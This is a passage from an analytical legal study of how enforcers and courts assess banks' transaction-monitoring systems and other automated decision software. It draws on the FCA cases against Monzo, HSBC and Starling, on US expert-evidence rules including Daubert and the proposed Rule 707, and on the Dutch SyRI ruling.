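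The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) to Monzo, an online bank, concerned a choice much like bunq's. Between October 2018 and August 2020, Monzo did not ask new customers what their accounts were for. It assumed that people would use a current account in ordinary ways, and relied largely on hand-written transaction-monitoring rules to catch those who did not. An early internal review concluded, with caveats and partly from small samples, that the bank was collecting enough information.

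In December 2017 the FCA asked how Monzo could get meaningful results from monitoring without knowing what activity to expect. The bank's compliance staff raised similar doubts in 2018, and in 2019 the officer responsible for preventing money laundering warned in a report that it was hard to recognise unusual payments without knowing the intended use of the account. Another report that year called Monzo's approach a "regulatory breach". An outside reviewer later opened 30 customer files and found no information about the purpose of any account. Monzo paid £21.1 million, which also covered later breaches of a ban on opening accounts for high-risk customers.

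When a bank's employees write "regulatory breach", it resembles a confession, but they cannot settle what the law requires. The Dutch supervisor DNB also judged bunq's method to be a breach and lost. The reports are better evidence that Monzo knew of a particular weakness and did not fix it while growing from 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million four years later. By then, a review that had found the checks sufficient for a small bank was a weak defence.

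Monzo also ignored a test result. In August 2018 it compared a random sample of 69,685 customers with a shared database of suspected fraudsters and found that 8.72% of them, about 6,000 people, matched. It did not start using the database to check new customers until July 2020. Unlike an employee's opinion about risk, which may be wrong, this test measured the problem and identified a remedy.

### Settings that could not work

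Threshold settings can be even better evidence than warnings, because an enforcer can check some of them with arithmetic. In 2016, HSBC replaced its six scenarios with 15 new ones and used a statistical method to set some 16,000 thresholds in a week. Under one scenario, 5.4 million retail customers would have caused an alert only if their yearly peak activity had risen to about 5,000 times its previous level. Under another, customers who typically spent £19,322 a month would have had to spend more than £153 million. An enforcer can prove without a sample or an expert that such a rule is useless for monitoring those customers. HSBC later judged the extreme thresholds to be a low risk, and other scenarios may have covered the same people, but an enforcer can fairly ask why the bank kept rules that could not work.

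The bank also had an estimate of recall. Before the change, it tested the new scenarios on just over 17,000 reports of suspicious activity that it had filed over the previous year. The scenarios covered 88% of the reports, but with the thresholds that HSBC then chose they would have identified only about 10%. This estimate is rough, because it counts only customers the bank had already noticed by some route, but the bank had the result before it went ahead.

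Banks test thresholds in two ways. In "above the line" testing, analysts review the alerts to see how many were worth raising. In "below the line" testing, they review transactions that caused no alert, as in an elusion sample. HSBC's manual required staff to review the thresholds at least once a year. But the bank took threshold tuning out of the 2016 project to finish sooner. When it did start testing, it tested only above the line, so it had no way of knowing what the thresholds missed.

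When HSBC finally tuned the thresholds, monthly alerts fell by 48%, from about 319,000 to 165,000. Yet about 13% of the customers flagged afterwards would not have caused an alert before. HSBC had thousands of thresholds instead of one, so it could raise those that produced too many pointless alerts and lower those that produced none. This is good evidence that a better setting had been available, although HSBC could not tune the thresholds until the new scenarios had the necessary data.

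A backlog of unreviewed alerts can make a well-set threshold useless. HSBC introduced one scenario that treated cash, cheques and electronic transfers alike, knowing it would produce a very large number of alerts. Nearly 35% of those alerts took longer than the bank's 90-day limit to review, although HSBC had hired about 650 people to help.

The old system had avoided backlogs with suppression rules, which closed alerts before anyone saw them. By 2015 the rules were closing 67% of all alerts. In 2011 the bank discovered that one rule had closed every alert on retail accounts in Wales. Staff then reviewed the 89,000 alerts it had closed and filed 1,780 reports with the authorities, or one for every 50. Nobody could establish why the rule existed.

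A later check gave a much lower figure. HSBC reviewed 100,000 of the 4.4 million alerts that the rules had closed between 2008 and 2016 and filed 68 reports, about one for every 1,470. The sample was not random, because it included every closed alert on a high-risk customer. Even so, the bank could have argued that most of the suppressed alerts were not worth reading. The FCA's case was stronger on process. HSBC had not reviewed the rules each year as its manual required, and when it finally examined them in 2013, it often could not work out their purpose.

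The same questions apply to a machine-learning system that closes low-scoring alerts. An enforcer can ask who approved the cut-off, whether anyone has since reviewed a sample of the closed alerts, and what that person found. The bank has to answer from its records, however complicated the model is.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling, another online bank, describes a misconfigured sanctions check. From July 2017, the system compared customers' names only with those of sanctioned people who were British citizens or residents, who made up 39 of the 3,088 people on the official list. At least one sanctioned person opened an account. The system produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers between July 2022 and the end of January 2023. When Starling corrected the fault and screened its 3.5 million customers again, it got about 48,000 alerts.

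A monthly count of alerts would have exposed this, but Starling did not keep one. It had no formal method for testing the screening and no record of any tests. The FCA inferred that nobody had tested it, much as DNB counted missing records against bunq. In a March 2021 letter, the FCA had also told Starling that it was screening customers only against people with known links to the UK. The letter is damaging because it described essentially the same fault almost two years before the bank corrected it.

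Starling's £29 million fine also covered 54,359 accounts that it opened despite an agreed ban on taking on high-risk customers. The engineers who had to change the software had never heard of the ban. The enforcer needed little evidence about how much care Starling took, because the ban was a specific requirement and each account opened for a high-risk customer breached it.

Metro Bank automated its transaction monitoring in 2016, but a fault in the data feed meant that the system did not monitor transactions made on the day a customer opened an account, or later ones until the bank updated the account record. A machine-learning monitor relying on the same feed would have missed them too. According to the FCA, which fined the bank £16 million, Metro had no consistent check that all relevant transactions were reaching the system until December 2020, more than four and a half years after its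 launch.

The systems at HSBC and Monzo applied hand-written rules, and Starling's compared customers with lists, so these cases are precedents for learned systems only by analogy. The FCA may soon bring a case that sets a more direct precedent. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the regulator has found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms, and that lawyers warn enforcement could follow.

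### What validation should contain

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on what a bank should do before relying on a model. They defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. They asked banks to have each model challenged by people who had not built it, and to ensure those people had enough expertise and influence to get it changed.

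Validation under this guidance had three parts. Validators first examined whether the design was sound, including the theory, the data and the reasons for each important assumption. HSBC would have struggled here, because nobody could explain its suppression rules. Validators also compared the model's outputs with actual outcomes, for instance by checking whether loans it rated as safe were repaid. Finally, the bank had to keep monitoring the model in use, because customers, products and data feeds change. This monitoring would have included a count of alerts at Starling or a reconciliation of data at Metro.

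A machine-learning model that monitors for money laundering is harder to validate than a lending model. A lender eventually finds out which borrowers defaulted, but a bank's past reports omit the launderers it missed. A model can therefore score well against those reports by repeating the bank's old mistakes. HSBC's test on 17,000 past reports had this weakness. Validators also need to review some customers whom neither the old system nor the new one flagged.

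The guidance also covered models that a bank buys. Suppliers may keep their code secret, but the bank was still supposed to obtain their test results and check the product's performance on its own customers. South Wales Police and Rite Aid did neither. The guidance did not apply to them, but it is still a useful description of what a careful buyer can do without seeing the code.

### Departures from guidance

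Supervisors can revise or withdraw guidance, so an enforcer has to use the version in force when the firm ran the model. Departing from that version does not usually prove a breach by itself. Under the British law on surveillance cameras, for example, police forces must have regard to a government code of practice, which states that face recognition systems should be "suitably validated". A failure to follow the code does not in itself make anyone liable, but courts may admit the code as evidence and take into account a force's failure to have regard to it.

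The Money Laundering Regulations 2007 had a similar provision. In deciding whether a bank had broken them, the FCA considered whether it had followed Treasury-approved industry guidance. US banking agencies adopted rules in 2021 confirming that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law and that they do not bring enforcement actions based on it. A US agency that objects to missing validation must therefore connect it to a legal requirement, for example by proving that the bank's practice was unsafe or unsound.

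Guidance is still valuable evidence under a duty of care because it shows what a competent firm could have known and done. If guidance recommended testing models, a bank that never tested its own would struggle to claim that the idea was unknown.

Following the guidance is not a complete defence. Monzo stopped verifying some customers' addresses, and some customers gave Buckingham Palace or 10 Downing Street as theirs. The FCA accepted that stopping these checks was not contrary to the guidance of the time. But the bank's own policy was to serve only people living in the UK, and it could not enforce that policy without knowing where customers lived.

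A firm's own manual can therefore count for more than a regulator's guidance. HSBC's manual required yearly reviews, and monthly reviews for some settings. The regulations separately required banks to manage compliance with their own procedures, so HSBC's failure to follow the manual was part of the legal breach. Firms may respond by promising less in their manuals. Starling's case limits that risk, because the FCA treated the lack of a testing method as a failing in itself.

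### Good records of a bad system

A firm's records can make a poor system look adequate. After HSBC introduced its new scenarios, it calculated that they covered 94% of the risks it had identified. The FCA objected that this figure did not reflect how serious the remaining gaps were. The assessment had found 124 high-risk gaps, including one for payment patterns that can indicate modern slavery. A count of covered risks can also ignore thresholds, so a rule that applies only if a customer spends £153 million in a month still counts as coverage. Enforcers and bank directors who read only the summary of a validation report would miss these problems.

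Enforcers also choose which records to quote. A large bank produces many internal reports, and some will contain warnings about problems that never occurred. Once a system has failed, a warning about that failure looks more convincing than it may have at the time. To judge whether ignoring the warning was careless, a court would need to know how specific it was, what the remedy would have cost and how many similar warnings the bank was dealing with. HSBC's repeated findings about the same thresholds are stronger evidence by these criteria than a single audit remark would be.

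Using internal reports as evidence may also discourage employees from writing candid ones. Someone who has read the Monzo notice might hesitate to write "regulatory breach". Regulators can reduce this effect by holding missing records against a firm and rewarding firms that investigate themselves. Starling's own review found the fault in its screening, and the bank reported it to the FCA within about two weeks. The FCA took Starling's cooperation and repairs into account, although the fine was still large.

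The banks had strong reasons not to contest these cases. Settling early saved HSBC £27 million, Starling £12 million and Monzo £9 million, and Starling Bank (2024) said that it fully accepted the findings. A bank that refuses to settle can take its case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court that decides the facts for itself. Monzo might have had an argument there, because the British regulations require a bank to assess the purpose of an account and to obtain information about it "where appropriate". Like bunq, Monzo could have said that its assumption about ordinary customers was an assessment and that its monitoring would correct the exceptions. The FCA could have answered that Monzo kept the assumption even after its monitoring had found people using their accounts in other ways.

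## Expert evidence about the model and its admission in court

Judges need an explanation of most evidence about an automated system. A judge who reads that six of 3,000 unflagged customers should have been reported will not work out without help that the monitor probably finds only a third of such customers. An expert witness may give opinions on such questions, whereas an ordinary witness mostly has to keep to what they saw or did. How much the expert can say depends on how much of the system the firm discloses. The court must then decide whether the opinion is admissible, meaning whether it will consider it.

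### What each level of access reveals

An expert who has only a firm's list of past alerts can measure precision but little else. If the expert can also submit new cases, they can test the system with planted names or matched pairs.

The form of the output matters too. Suppose the monitor flags customers who score above 60, and the bank discloses the scores of the six customers it missed. If five of them scored between 50 and 60, a lower threshold would have caught those five. If all six scored below 10, no workable threshold would have caught them, and the monitor is too weak. A list that shows only which customers caused an alert cannot show whether the fault lies in the threshold or the monitor.

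Testing a model from outside cannot rule out faults in cases nobody tried. A monitor that uses 40 yes-or-no features can receive more than a trillion different combinations. It might ignore large cash deposits only when the customer is under 25 and also receives money from abroad, and an expert testing from outside would find this only by trying that combination.

A list of the model's features, a record of where its training labels came from and a log of changes can show an expert where to look. If a bank's feature list included neither age nor any proxy for it, an expert could explain, without running the model, why it missed someone like bunq's unusually young customer. But documents record what the developers intended, and the software may do something different. A specification may require a check against the whole sanctions list while the software compares names with only 39 people.

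An expert who can read the code can answer most questions about hand-written software. Anyone who read the line in Robodebt's program that divided annual income by 26 would have known how it calculated a debt. An expert can learn much less from the code of a learned system, because which customers it flags depends on its fitted parameters, the numbers that training produced. With both the code and the parameters, an expert can run the exact model on any customer and reproduce a past score. With the training data as well, the expert can retrain the model without a particular feature and measure the difference, much as Upstart's monitor did.

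Even with full access to a model, an expert may be unable to explain a score in plain words, since the model can have millions of parameters. Experts therefore use tools that divide a score among the features, and the result can depend on which customer they choose for comparison. Suppose a young customer who makes large deposits scores 80, while a customer with only one of these traits, or neither, scores 20. If the comparison is an older customer who makes small deposits, a common method (Shapley values) attributes 30 points of the difference to age and 30 to deposits. If the comparison is an older customer who also makes large deposits, it attributes all 60 to age. Both results are correct, so an expert who presents only one has to justify the comparison.

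### Trivago's highlighted offers

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces consumer law, sued the hotel comparison site Trivago in 2018. For each hotel, Trivago collected offers from several booking sites and displayed one most prominently. Booking sites paid Trivago whenever a user clicked on their offers. Australian law forbids misleading conduct in trade but does not say how a comparison site should rank offers.

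In Trivago's own data, the highlighted offer was more expensive than an available alternative 66.8% of the time. The ACCC could establish this from outputs alone, and it was strong evidence against any claim that the site highlighted the cheapest offer. It did not settle the case, because a more expensive offer might have been better in another way, such as including free cancellation.

To answer that, the court needed to know why the algorithm preferred one offer to another. Computer scientists for both sides analysed the algorithm, which gave each offer a composite score in which the booking site's fee was a very significant factor. In January 2020 Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court found that Trivago had misled consumers into thinking that the highlighted offer was the cheapest or had some other quality that made it the most attractive. The ruling did not depend on whether people or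 data had set the algorithm's weights. Trivago lost its appeal that November, and in 2022 the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million.

The expert evidence was so useful partly because the ACCC had to prove that the algorithm worked differently from what Trivago led users to believe, which an expert with access to the algorithm could show directly. The ACCC did not have to prove that the ranking was worse than a competent firm's. In a case about a bank's monitoring software, by contrast, the experts could agree on every detail of the software and still disagree about whether it was adequate.

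### RI Advice and the competent practitioner

ASIC v RI Advice (2022) dealt with how a court should judge adequacy in a technical field. Many independent financial advisers worked under RI Advice's licence. Between 2014 and 2020 the advisers suffered nine cybersecurity incidents, and in one an intruder had access for months to a server holding client data. ASIC alleged that RI Advice had breached its duties to have adequate risk management systems and to do everything necessary to provide its services efficiently, honestly and fairly. The case concerned security measures such as passwords and backups, not software that makes decisions about customers.

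Financial firms often have to meet the standard that the public would reasonably expect. Justice Rofe held that for cybersecurity a court should instead ask what a reasonable person qualified in the field would expect, because members of the public cannot say which controls a firm needs. The court would normally need expert evidence to answer that question. The judge also accepted that no firm can reduce cybersecurity risk to zero, so an intrusion does not by itself prove that the controls were inadequate.

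The same reasoning fits transaction monitoring. Few members of the public could say what recall a bank should achieve, or how often it should review its thresholds. On this approach, an enforcer needs a witness who knows what competent banks do, and a bank can call one who disagrees. The judgment is not strong authority, because the parties had agreed on the declarations and on a payment of A$750,000 towards ASIC's costs. Nobody argued that a judge can recognise an inadequate system without expert help. Sometimes a judge can, as with HSBC's rule that ignored customers until their monthly spending passed £153 million.

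### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Courts differ in how strictly they screen experts. Australian law admits an opinion based wholly or substantially on specialised knowledge. Dutch administrative courts have no equivalent of the American screening rules. They weigh whatever each side submits and can appoint their own expert.

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side offering the expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, it is the product of reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reliably applies those principles and methods to the case.

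The Supreme Court explained how judges should assess the reliability of expert testimony in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993). A judge should consider whether the method can be tested and has been, its known or potential error rate, whether it has been peer reviewed, what standards control its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. No single factor is decisive. Courts had previously asked mainly about general acceptance, the test from Frye v. United States (1923), and some states still do. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's task to testimony from engineers and other technical experts, who would include data scientists.

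A December 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not" to Rule 702. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, many courts and litigants had treated the rule's requirements as questions of weight. A judge would admit a doubtful method and leave the jury to decide how much to believe it. The amendment makes clear that the judge must first find it more likely than not that the method is reliable.

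Two appeal rulings in 2025 show how courts apply Rule 702 to expert evidence. In Engilis v. Monsanto, a cancer patient blamed a weedkiller, but the patient's medical expert had not reliably ruled out obesity as the cause. The Ninth Circuit upheld the expert's exclusion and stated that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favour of admission. In EcoFactor v. Google, the Federal Circuit ordered a new trial on patent damages because the licences did not support an expert's testimony that earlier licensees had agreed to a particular royalty rate. An enforcer's expert likewise risks exclusion for testimony that goes beyond what a firm's documents support. If a bank's validation report records only that nobody tested the model on business customers, the expert cannot testify that the bank knew the model failed on them.

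### An expert against a bank's monitor

Suppose an enforcer sues the bank from the sampling example in a US federal court. The enforcer's expert concludes that the learned monitor has a recall of about 34%, based on the six customers whom analysts found in the random sample.

The conclusion is testable because the bank can draw its own sample and check it. If an expert said only that a monitor is inadequate because nobody can explain its scores, no observation could show that opinion to be wrong. Statisticians also generally accept random sampling, and its theory has been in textbooks for decades.

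Daubert's error-rate factor concerns the expert's own method, not the monitor's error rate, which the expert is trying to prove. Part of that method's error is sampling error, which gave the range of 19% to 58%. The rest comes from the analysts' judgments, which the expert can test with a blind second review. If the two groups of analysts agree on only three of the six customers, the bank will argue that the method cannot reliably tell a launderer from an honest trader.

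The analysts should work from a written definition of a reportable customer, which the expert sets before anyone opens a file. Otherwise, the bank can suggest that the analysts adjusted their judgments to suit the enforcer.

Even if the judge accepts the sample, the expert may draw too strong a conclusion from it. A recall of 34% shows that the bank's system missed customers, but not that machine learning was the cause. A broken data feed may have kept payments from the model, or analysts may have closed valid alerts. An expert who blames the model has to rule out these other causes, as the medical expert in Engilis had to rule out obesity, and outputs alone may not be enough to do so. The enforcer can avoid this difficulty by alleging that the bank's process as a whole was inadequate, as DNB did against bunq.

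American courts generally do not let an expert testify that a firm broke the law. The expert may say that the monitor misses about two thirds of relevant customers, that similar banks review a sample of unflagged customers every year, and that this bank never did. The judge or jury decides whether the bank's monitoring was inadequate. Judges screen expert evidence less strictly when there is no jury, because they can disregard a weak opinion later, but they must still base their findings on reliable evidence.

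To admit the evidence, the judge needs to find only that the method is more likely than not reliable, but a prosecutor must still prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt. In a criminal case, the analysts may also have to testify. In Smith v. Arizona (2024), the Supreme Court limited an expert's use of statements by a laboratory analyst who was absent from the trial. The Advisory Committee's survey of later cases found that most courts now also forbid the expert to rely on an absent analyst's report. If a bank's analysts drew up their judgments for a prosecution, the defence could argue that the same restrictions apply to those judgments.

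Experts can also lose credibility for reasons unrelated to their method. In Kohls v. Ellison, a challenge to Minnesota's deepfake law, the state's attorney general submitted a declaration from an expert on AI and misinformation. The expert had used a chatbot to help draft it, and it cited articles that did not exist. In January 2025 the judge excluded the whole declaration, although the expert's qualifications were not in doubt.

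### Source code and the maker's own tests

American courts have had more practice judging the reliability of complex software in disputes over DNA programs than in any other field. When several people have touched a gun, a laboratory may recover a mixture of their DNA that an analyst cannot separate by eye. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix simulate many ways the mixture could have arisen, then calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA result if the suspect contributed, divided by its probability if the suspect did not. Unlike a bank's monitor, both programs use statistical models that people wrote rather than models learned from data, although laboratories calibrate STRmix on their own data.

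In State v. Pickett (2021), prosecutors in New Jersey relied on TrueAllele to link a murder suspect to a gun and a ski mask. The defence wanted its own expert to examine the source code before the court decided whether to admit the results. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, regarded the code as a trade secret. It offered an inspection on strict terms, and argued that reading the code was unnecessary and impractical. At ten lines an hour, one person would need about eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines.

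The appeal court ordered access to the code and to documents on testing, design, reported bugs and changes to the program, under a protective order that lets experts examine the code but forbids them to reveal it. The court was concerned that people connected with the company had carried out many of the validation studies. It also had good reason to think code review finds things that validation misses. A defence expert who examined the Forensic Statistical Tool, which New York City's laboratory had used in many cases, found that it sometimes discarded data in a way the laboratory had not disclosed.

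United States v. Gissantaner (2021) concerned the next step, whether to admit the result. Police had found a gun in a chest, and the STRmix program analysed the DNA on it, which came from at least three people. The program attributed 7% of the DNA to the defendant and gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million to one. A federal trial judge excluded the evidence. The Sixth Circuit applied the Daubert factors and reversed.

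On error rates, the Sixth Circuit cited a study that compared DNA mixtures with 300,000 people known not to have contributed. STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of them, which leaves about 2,700 false inclusions, most of them with low likelihood ratios, as theory predicts. If the program's statistical model is right, at most one non-contributor in 100 should get a ratio of 100 or more, and at most one in 49 million a ratio of 49 million or more. A study of 300,000 people cannot confirm the second figure, which therefore depends on the model being right. Even if none of them had scored that high, the study would have shown with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about one in 100,000.

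The defence also objected that STRmix's developers had written much of the supporting research. The court thought independent studies might be ideal, but said it is usually enough that other scientists have had the chance to review the work and identify flaws. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had appeared, and many laboratories used the program. Doubts about how well the local laboratory had tested mixtures in which one person contributed so little DNA concerned the weight of the evidence, which the jury could assess.

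This was the weakest part of the ruling. In 2016 a council of scientists advising the US president found such software validated only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. The developers later published results for smaller shares, but a program with good average results can still perform badly at the edge of its range. A 2024 review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, found too little public data for outsiders to assess the reliability of methods for interpreting DNA mixtures.

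The two rulings are compatible because New Jersey's court decided what the defence may examine before a hearing, while the Sixth Circuit decided what a proponent must show at the hearing. Both help an enforcer who challenges a learned monitor. If the bank relies on its supplier's validation study, Gissantaner suggests that the court will consider it even though the supplier has an interest in the result. Pickett supports a request to examine what the study leaves out. For a learned system, that request would cover the fitted parameters and test data as well as the code, since the code alone would reveal little.

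### The draft rule on machine output

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a proponent might avoid it by calling no expert and having a technician report the software's output. The Advisory Committee gives the example of a witness who testifies to a face recognition match, having "pressed the button", but has no idea how the system works.

In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to publish a proposed Rule 707, with the Justice Department opposed. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. Proskauer, a law firm, reports that the committee's example was an AI diagnosis offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor had missed something. The proposal exempted simple instruments such as thermometers.

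The public comment period ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The most common objection was to the word "machine". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. Proskauer reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, feared that courts would apply the stricter test to location data and surveillance footage. Others worried about the cost of experts for poorer litigants.

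Critics also disagreed about whether the problem exists. The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covers AI output and that the proposal addressed speculative needs. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some commenters thought the rule would encourage parties to do this. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth was right about the draft's effect, because it added a requirement where the rules had no clear one.

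On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the draft without sending it out for a second round of comments. The new version replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and required notice to the other side. The proponent would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies.

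The accompanying note is the most detailed official guide so far to how an American judge might examine a learned system. The judge would consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether others could reproduce or audit its output. The note also mentions whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system and whether the opponent has access to it, the two issues in the DNA cases. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the court should usually find that the proponent has not shown it to be reliable. An expert could still show reliability by describing how developers trained the system and presenting studies that show a low error rate.

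The Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting committees, took no action on Rule 707 in June. In August the U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) left out Rule 707 but included a change to Rule 104 that would write the more-likely-than-not standard into the general rule on admissibility.

The Advisory Committee met again in Boston on 15 October 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a panel on deepfakes, at which OpenAI and Meta staff doubted that anyone would be able to detect fabricated images reliably, but no vote on Rule 707. The judiciary normally publishes proposals each August, so Rule 707 could not go out for comment again before August 2027 or take effect before December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) similarly estimated that the rule was more than three years away.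 Ontario may act sooner. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that a committee there expected to release its own draft in November 2026.

*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) summarises a different solution, proposed by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt. Witnesses generally cannot repeat in court what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend this ban, and its existing exceptions, to what an AI system told them. The committee had doubted that hearsay rules suit AI, because their remedy is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine software. Bellin's proposal would close the gap for casual uses, such as a police officer reporting a chatbot's opinion of who committed a crime. It is less clear how the exceptions, which developed around human speakers, would be used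 to test a statistical model.

### An enforcer that offers its own model

Supervisors hold data from many banks, so they can train their own models. Suppose a US regulator sues a bank and runs such a model on the bank's customers. The model identifies 1,500 people as customers the bank should have reported, and an investigator who knows nothing about the model's design presents the list in federal court. The revised Rule 707 would apply, because the list is the product of AI, no expert supports it, and a person who reached the same conclusion would be giving expert testimony.

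The regulator would have to notify the bank and would ordinarily need an expert. If the regulator had trained the model on large high-street banks, the bank could object that its own customers are younger and make payments differently. A model that found most of the money launderers at other banks might flag many honest students at this one. The regulator would need to show that it had tested the model on customers like these, and could not rely on the model's hit rate at other banks.

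The draft's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. Hand-written rules that recommend customers for investigation could count as AI, so a regulator could not be sure of avoiding the draft rule by using simpler software. Simpler software would still be easier to defend, because an investigator can explain a rule about cash deposits and the bank can check each result.

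A regulator can use a model to find evidence without offering the model's conclusions as evidence. DNB used an outlier model to help choose which bunq customers to examine, and people then read those customers' files. If the files prove the breach, the model's accuracy hardly matters, although it remains relevant to any claim about how common such breaches are.

The rule also should not apply when an enforcer presents the output of the bank's monitor to show what the monitor did. If the monitor gave a planted launderer a score of 3, the enforcer needs to prove only that it gave that score, not that the score was accurate. This changes if the enforcer uses a high score from the same monitor as proof that a real customer was laundering money. The monitor's accuracy then matters, and an enforcer that has spent the trial attacking that accuracy would have difficulty defending it.

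Until a new rule takes effect, a federal judge who wants to exclude such a list must rely on the existing rules. Rule 701 forbids ordinary witnesses to give opinions based on specialised knowledge, but the investigator could claim to be reporting a result rather than giving an opinion. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a system's output by showing that the system produces an accurate result. According to the committee's note, however, the threshold for authenticity is much lower than the threshold for reliability. A regulator could therefore get the list admitted with little support, but a judge would have no good reason to give it much weight. Calling the model's builder as a witness is safer, and the builder should expect the bank to ask for the code, the fitted parameters and the test results.

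## When the system cannot be inspected

A bank may refuse to hand over the code, parameters and test results that an enforcer's expert needs, or may never have received them from its supplier. The enforcer will then want to argue that the secrecy itself proves a breach. This argument can succeed if the party keeping the secret has to justify its conduct. Otherwise, secrecy tends to protect that party. In England, people went to prison because of accounts produced by software they could not examine.

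### SyRI's secret risk model

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) was a Dutch government tool for finding benefit, allowance and tax fraud by combining records public bodies already held. The Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy groups, an association of psychotherapists and a trade union challenged it in court. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked.

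Several public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, would ask the social affairs minister to run a project in a particular area. The regulations listed 17 categories of data these bodies could supply, including work, housing, debts, pensions and education. The court found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that the list left out. A separate foundation replaced names and citizen numbers with codes, compared the records with a risk model, and decoded only the cases the model flagged. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate then decided which people were worth investigating, and the minister issued a "risk report" on each of them. The report could stay in a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it, but nobody had to tell the person concerned about it.

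The state said that SyRI used a simple decision tree, did not learn from data and did not predict who would commit fraud, which would make it a rule-based system. The court accepted that SyRI used no deep learning at the time, although the legislation left room for it. Each indicator in the model carried points, and only people whose total reached a cut-off became potential hits. One indicator might be that someone received welfare as a single person but a healthcare allowance as a married one.

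The state would not disclose the model, its indicators or the data used in particular projects, because people could then adjust their behaviour. It said the inspectorate had validated the model, but gave the court no way to check this.

The state did disclose that an indicator earned more points the less often it occurred, which shows why validation mattered. A rare fact is not necessarily suspicious. Suppose one indicator occurs in 1% of honest households and 1% of fraudulent ones, while another occurs in 20% of honest households and 80% of fraudulent ones. The common indicator multiplies the odds of fraud by four, and the rare one leaves them unchanged. A model that gave points for rarity alone would still score the rare indicator higher. Rarity was only one factor in SyRI's scores, so the model may have avoided this mistake, but the court could not check whether it had.

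### The fair-balance test

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A state may interfere with it only if the law provides for the interference and the interference is necessary in a democratic society for a purpose the article lists, which in the SyRI case was the country's economic well-being. The interference must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate, and the state must have no less intrusive way of achieving its purpose. These requirements call for a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so they argued only about whether the interference was justified.

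The court accepted part of the state's argument. It agreed that there was a pressing need to fight fraud, citing undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. When the claimants objected that SyRI's projects had not produced results, the court replied that European case law did not require the state to establish beforehand that the instrument worked.

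The state lost on proportionality because the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". It gave no information about which facts could properly indicate a higher risk, how the model worked or how the inspectorate had validated it. The court found it hard to see how someone named in a risk report could contest the report. People whose records had produced no report also could not check that the government had used their data on proper grounds.

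The court was also concerned about discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the claimants argued that this would confirm the districts' reputation. An inspector who searches only one district will find fraud only there, even if the rate is the same everywhere. The legislation also provided for adjusting the model based on investigators' findings. The court did not consider the choice of districts unlawful in itself, but it saw a risk that SyRI would link fraud to low economic status or an immigrant background. Without seeing the indicators, it could not tell whether the state had controlled that risk. The analysts' review of flagged cases did not reassure the court, because the way they selected cases was also secret.

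It also objected to the amount of data. Each participating body decided for itself whether its records were necessary, and no independent party reviewed the combined records before a project began.

On 5 February 2020 the court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. The state did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. The court did not find that the model was inaccurate or that any risk report was wrong, and it could hardly have done so, since it had not seen the model. Its ruling was about the legislation, which would have failed even if the model had been excellent.

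The ruling did not oblige the state to publish its models. The court objected to the lack of insight "or at least" the lack of legal safeguards to compensate for it, so confidential inspection by an independent body might have been enough. It also refused to order disclosure of the risk models used in two projects, because the claimants could seek that through a separate administrative procedure and the unlawfulness of the legislation did not in itself oblige the state to reveal them.

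### Why DNB could not use the same argument

In the SyRI case, the Dutch state had to justify an intrusion, so gaps in the evidence counted against it. In the 2022 ruling on bunq's customer profile, the gaps counted against DNB because it had to prove that the bank had broken the law. If bunq had refused to explain its data analysis at all, the tribunal would have known as little about the profile as The Hague court knew about SyRI, but under the ordinary burden of proof the lack of information would have favoured the bank.

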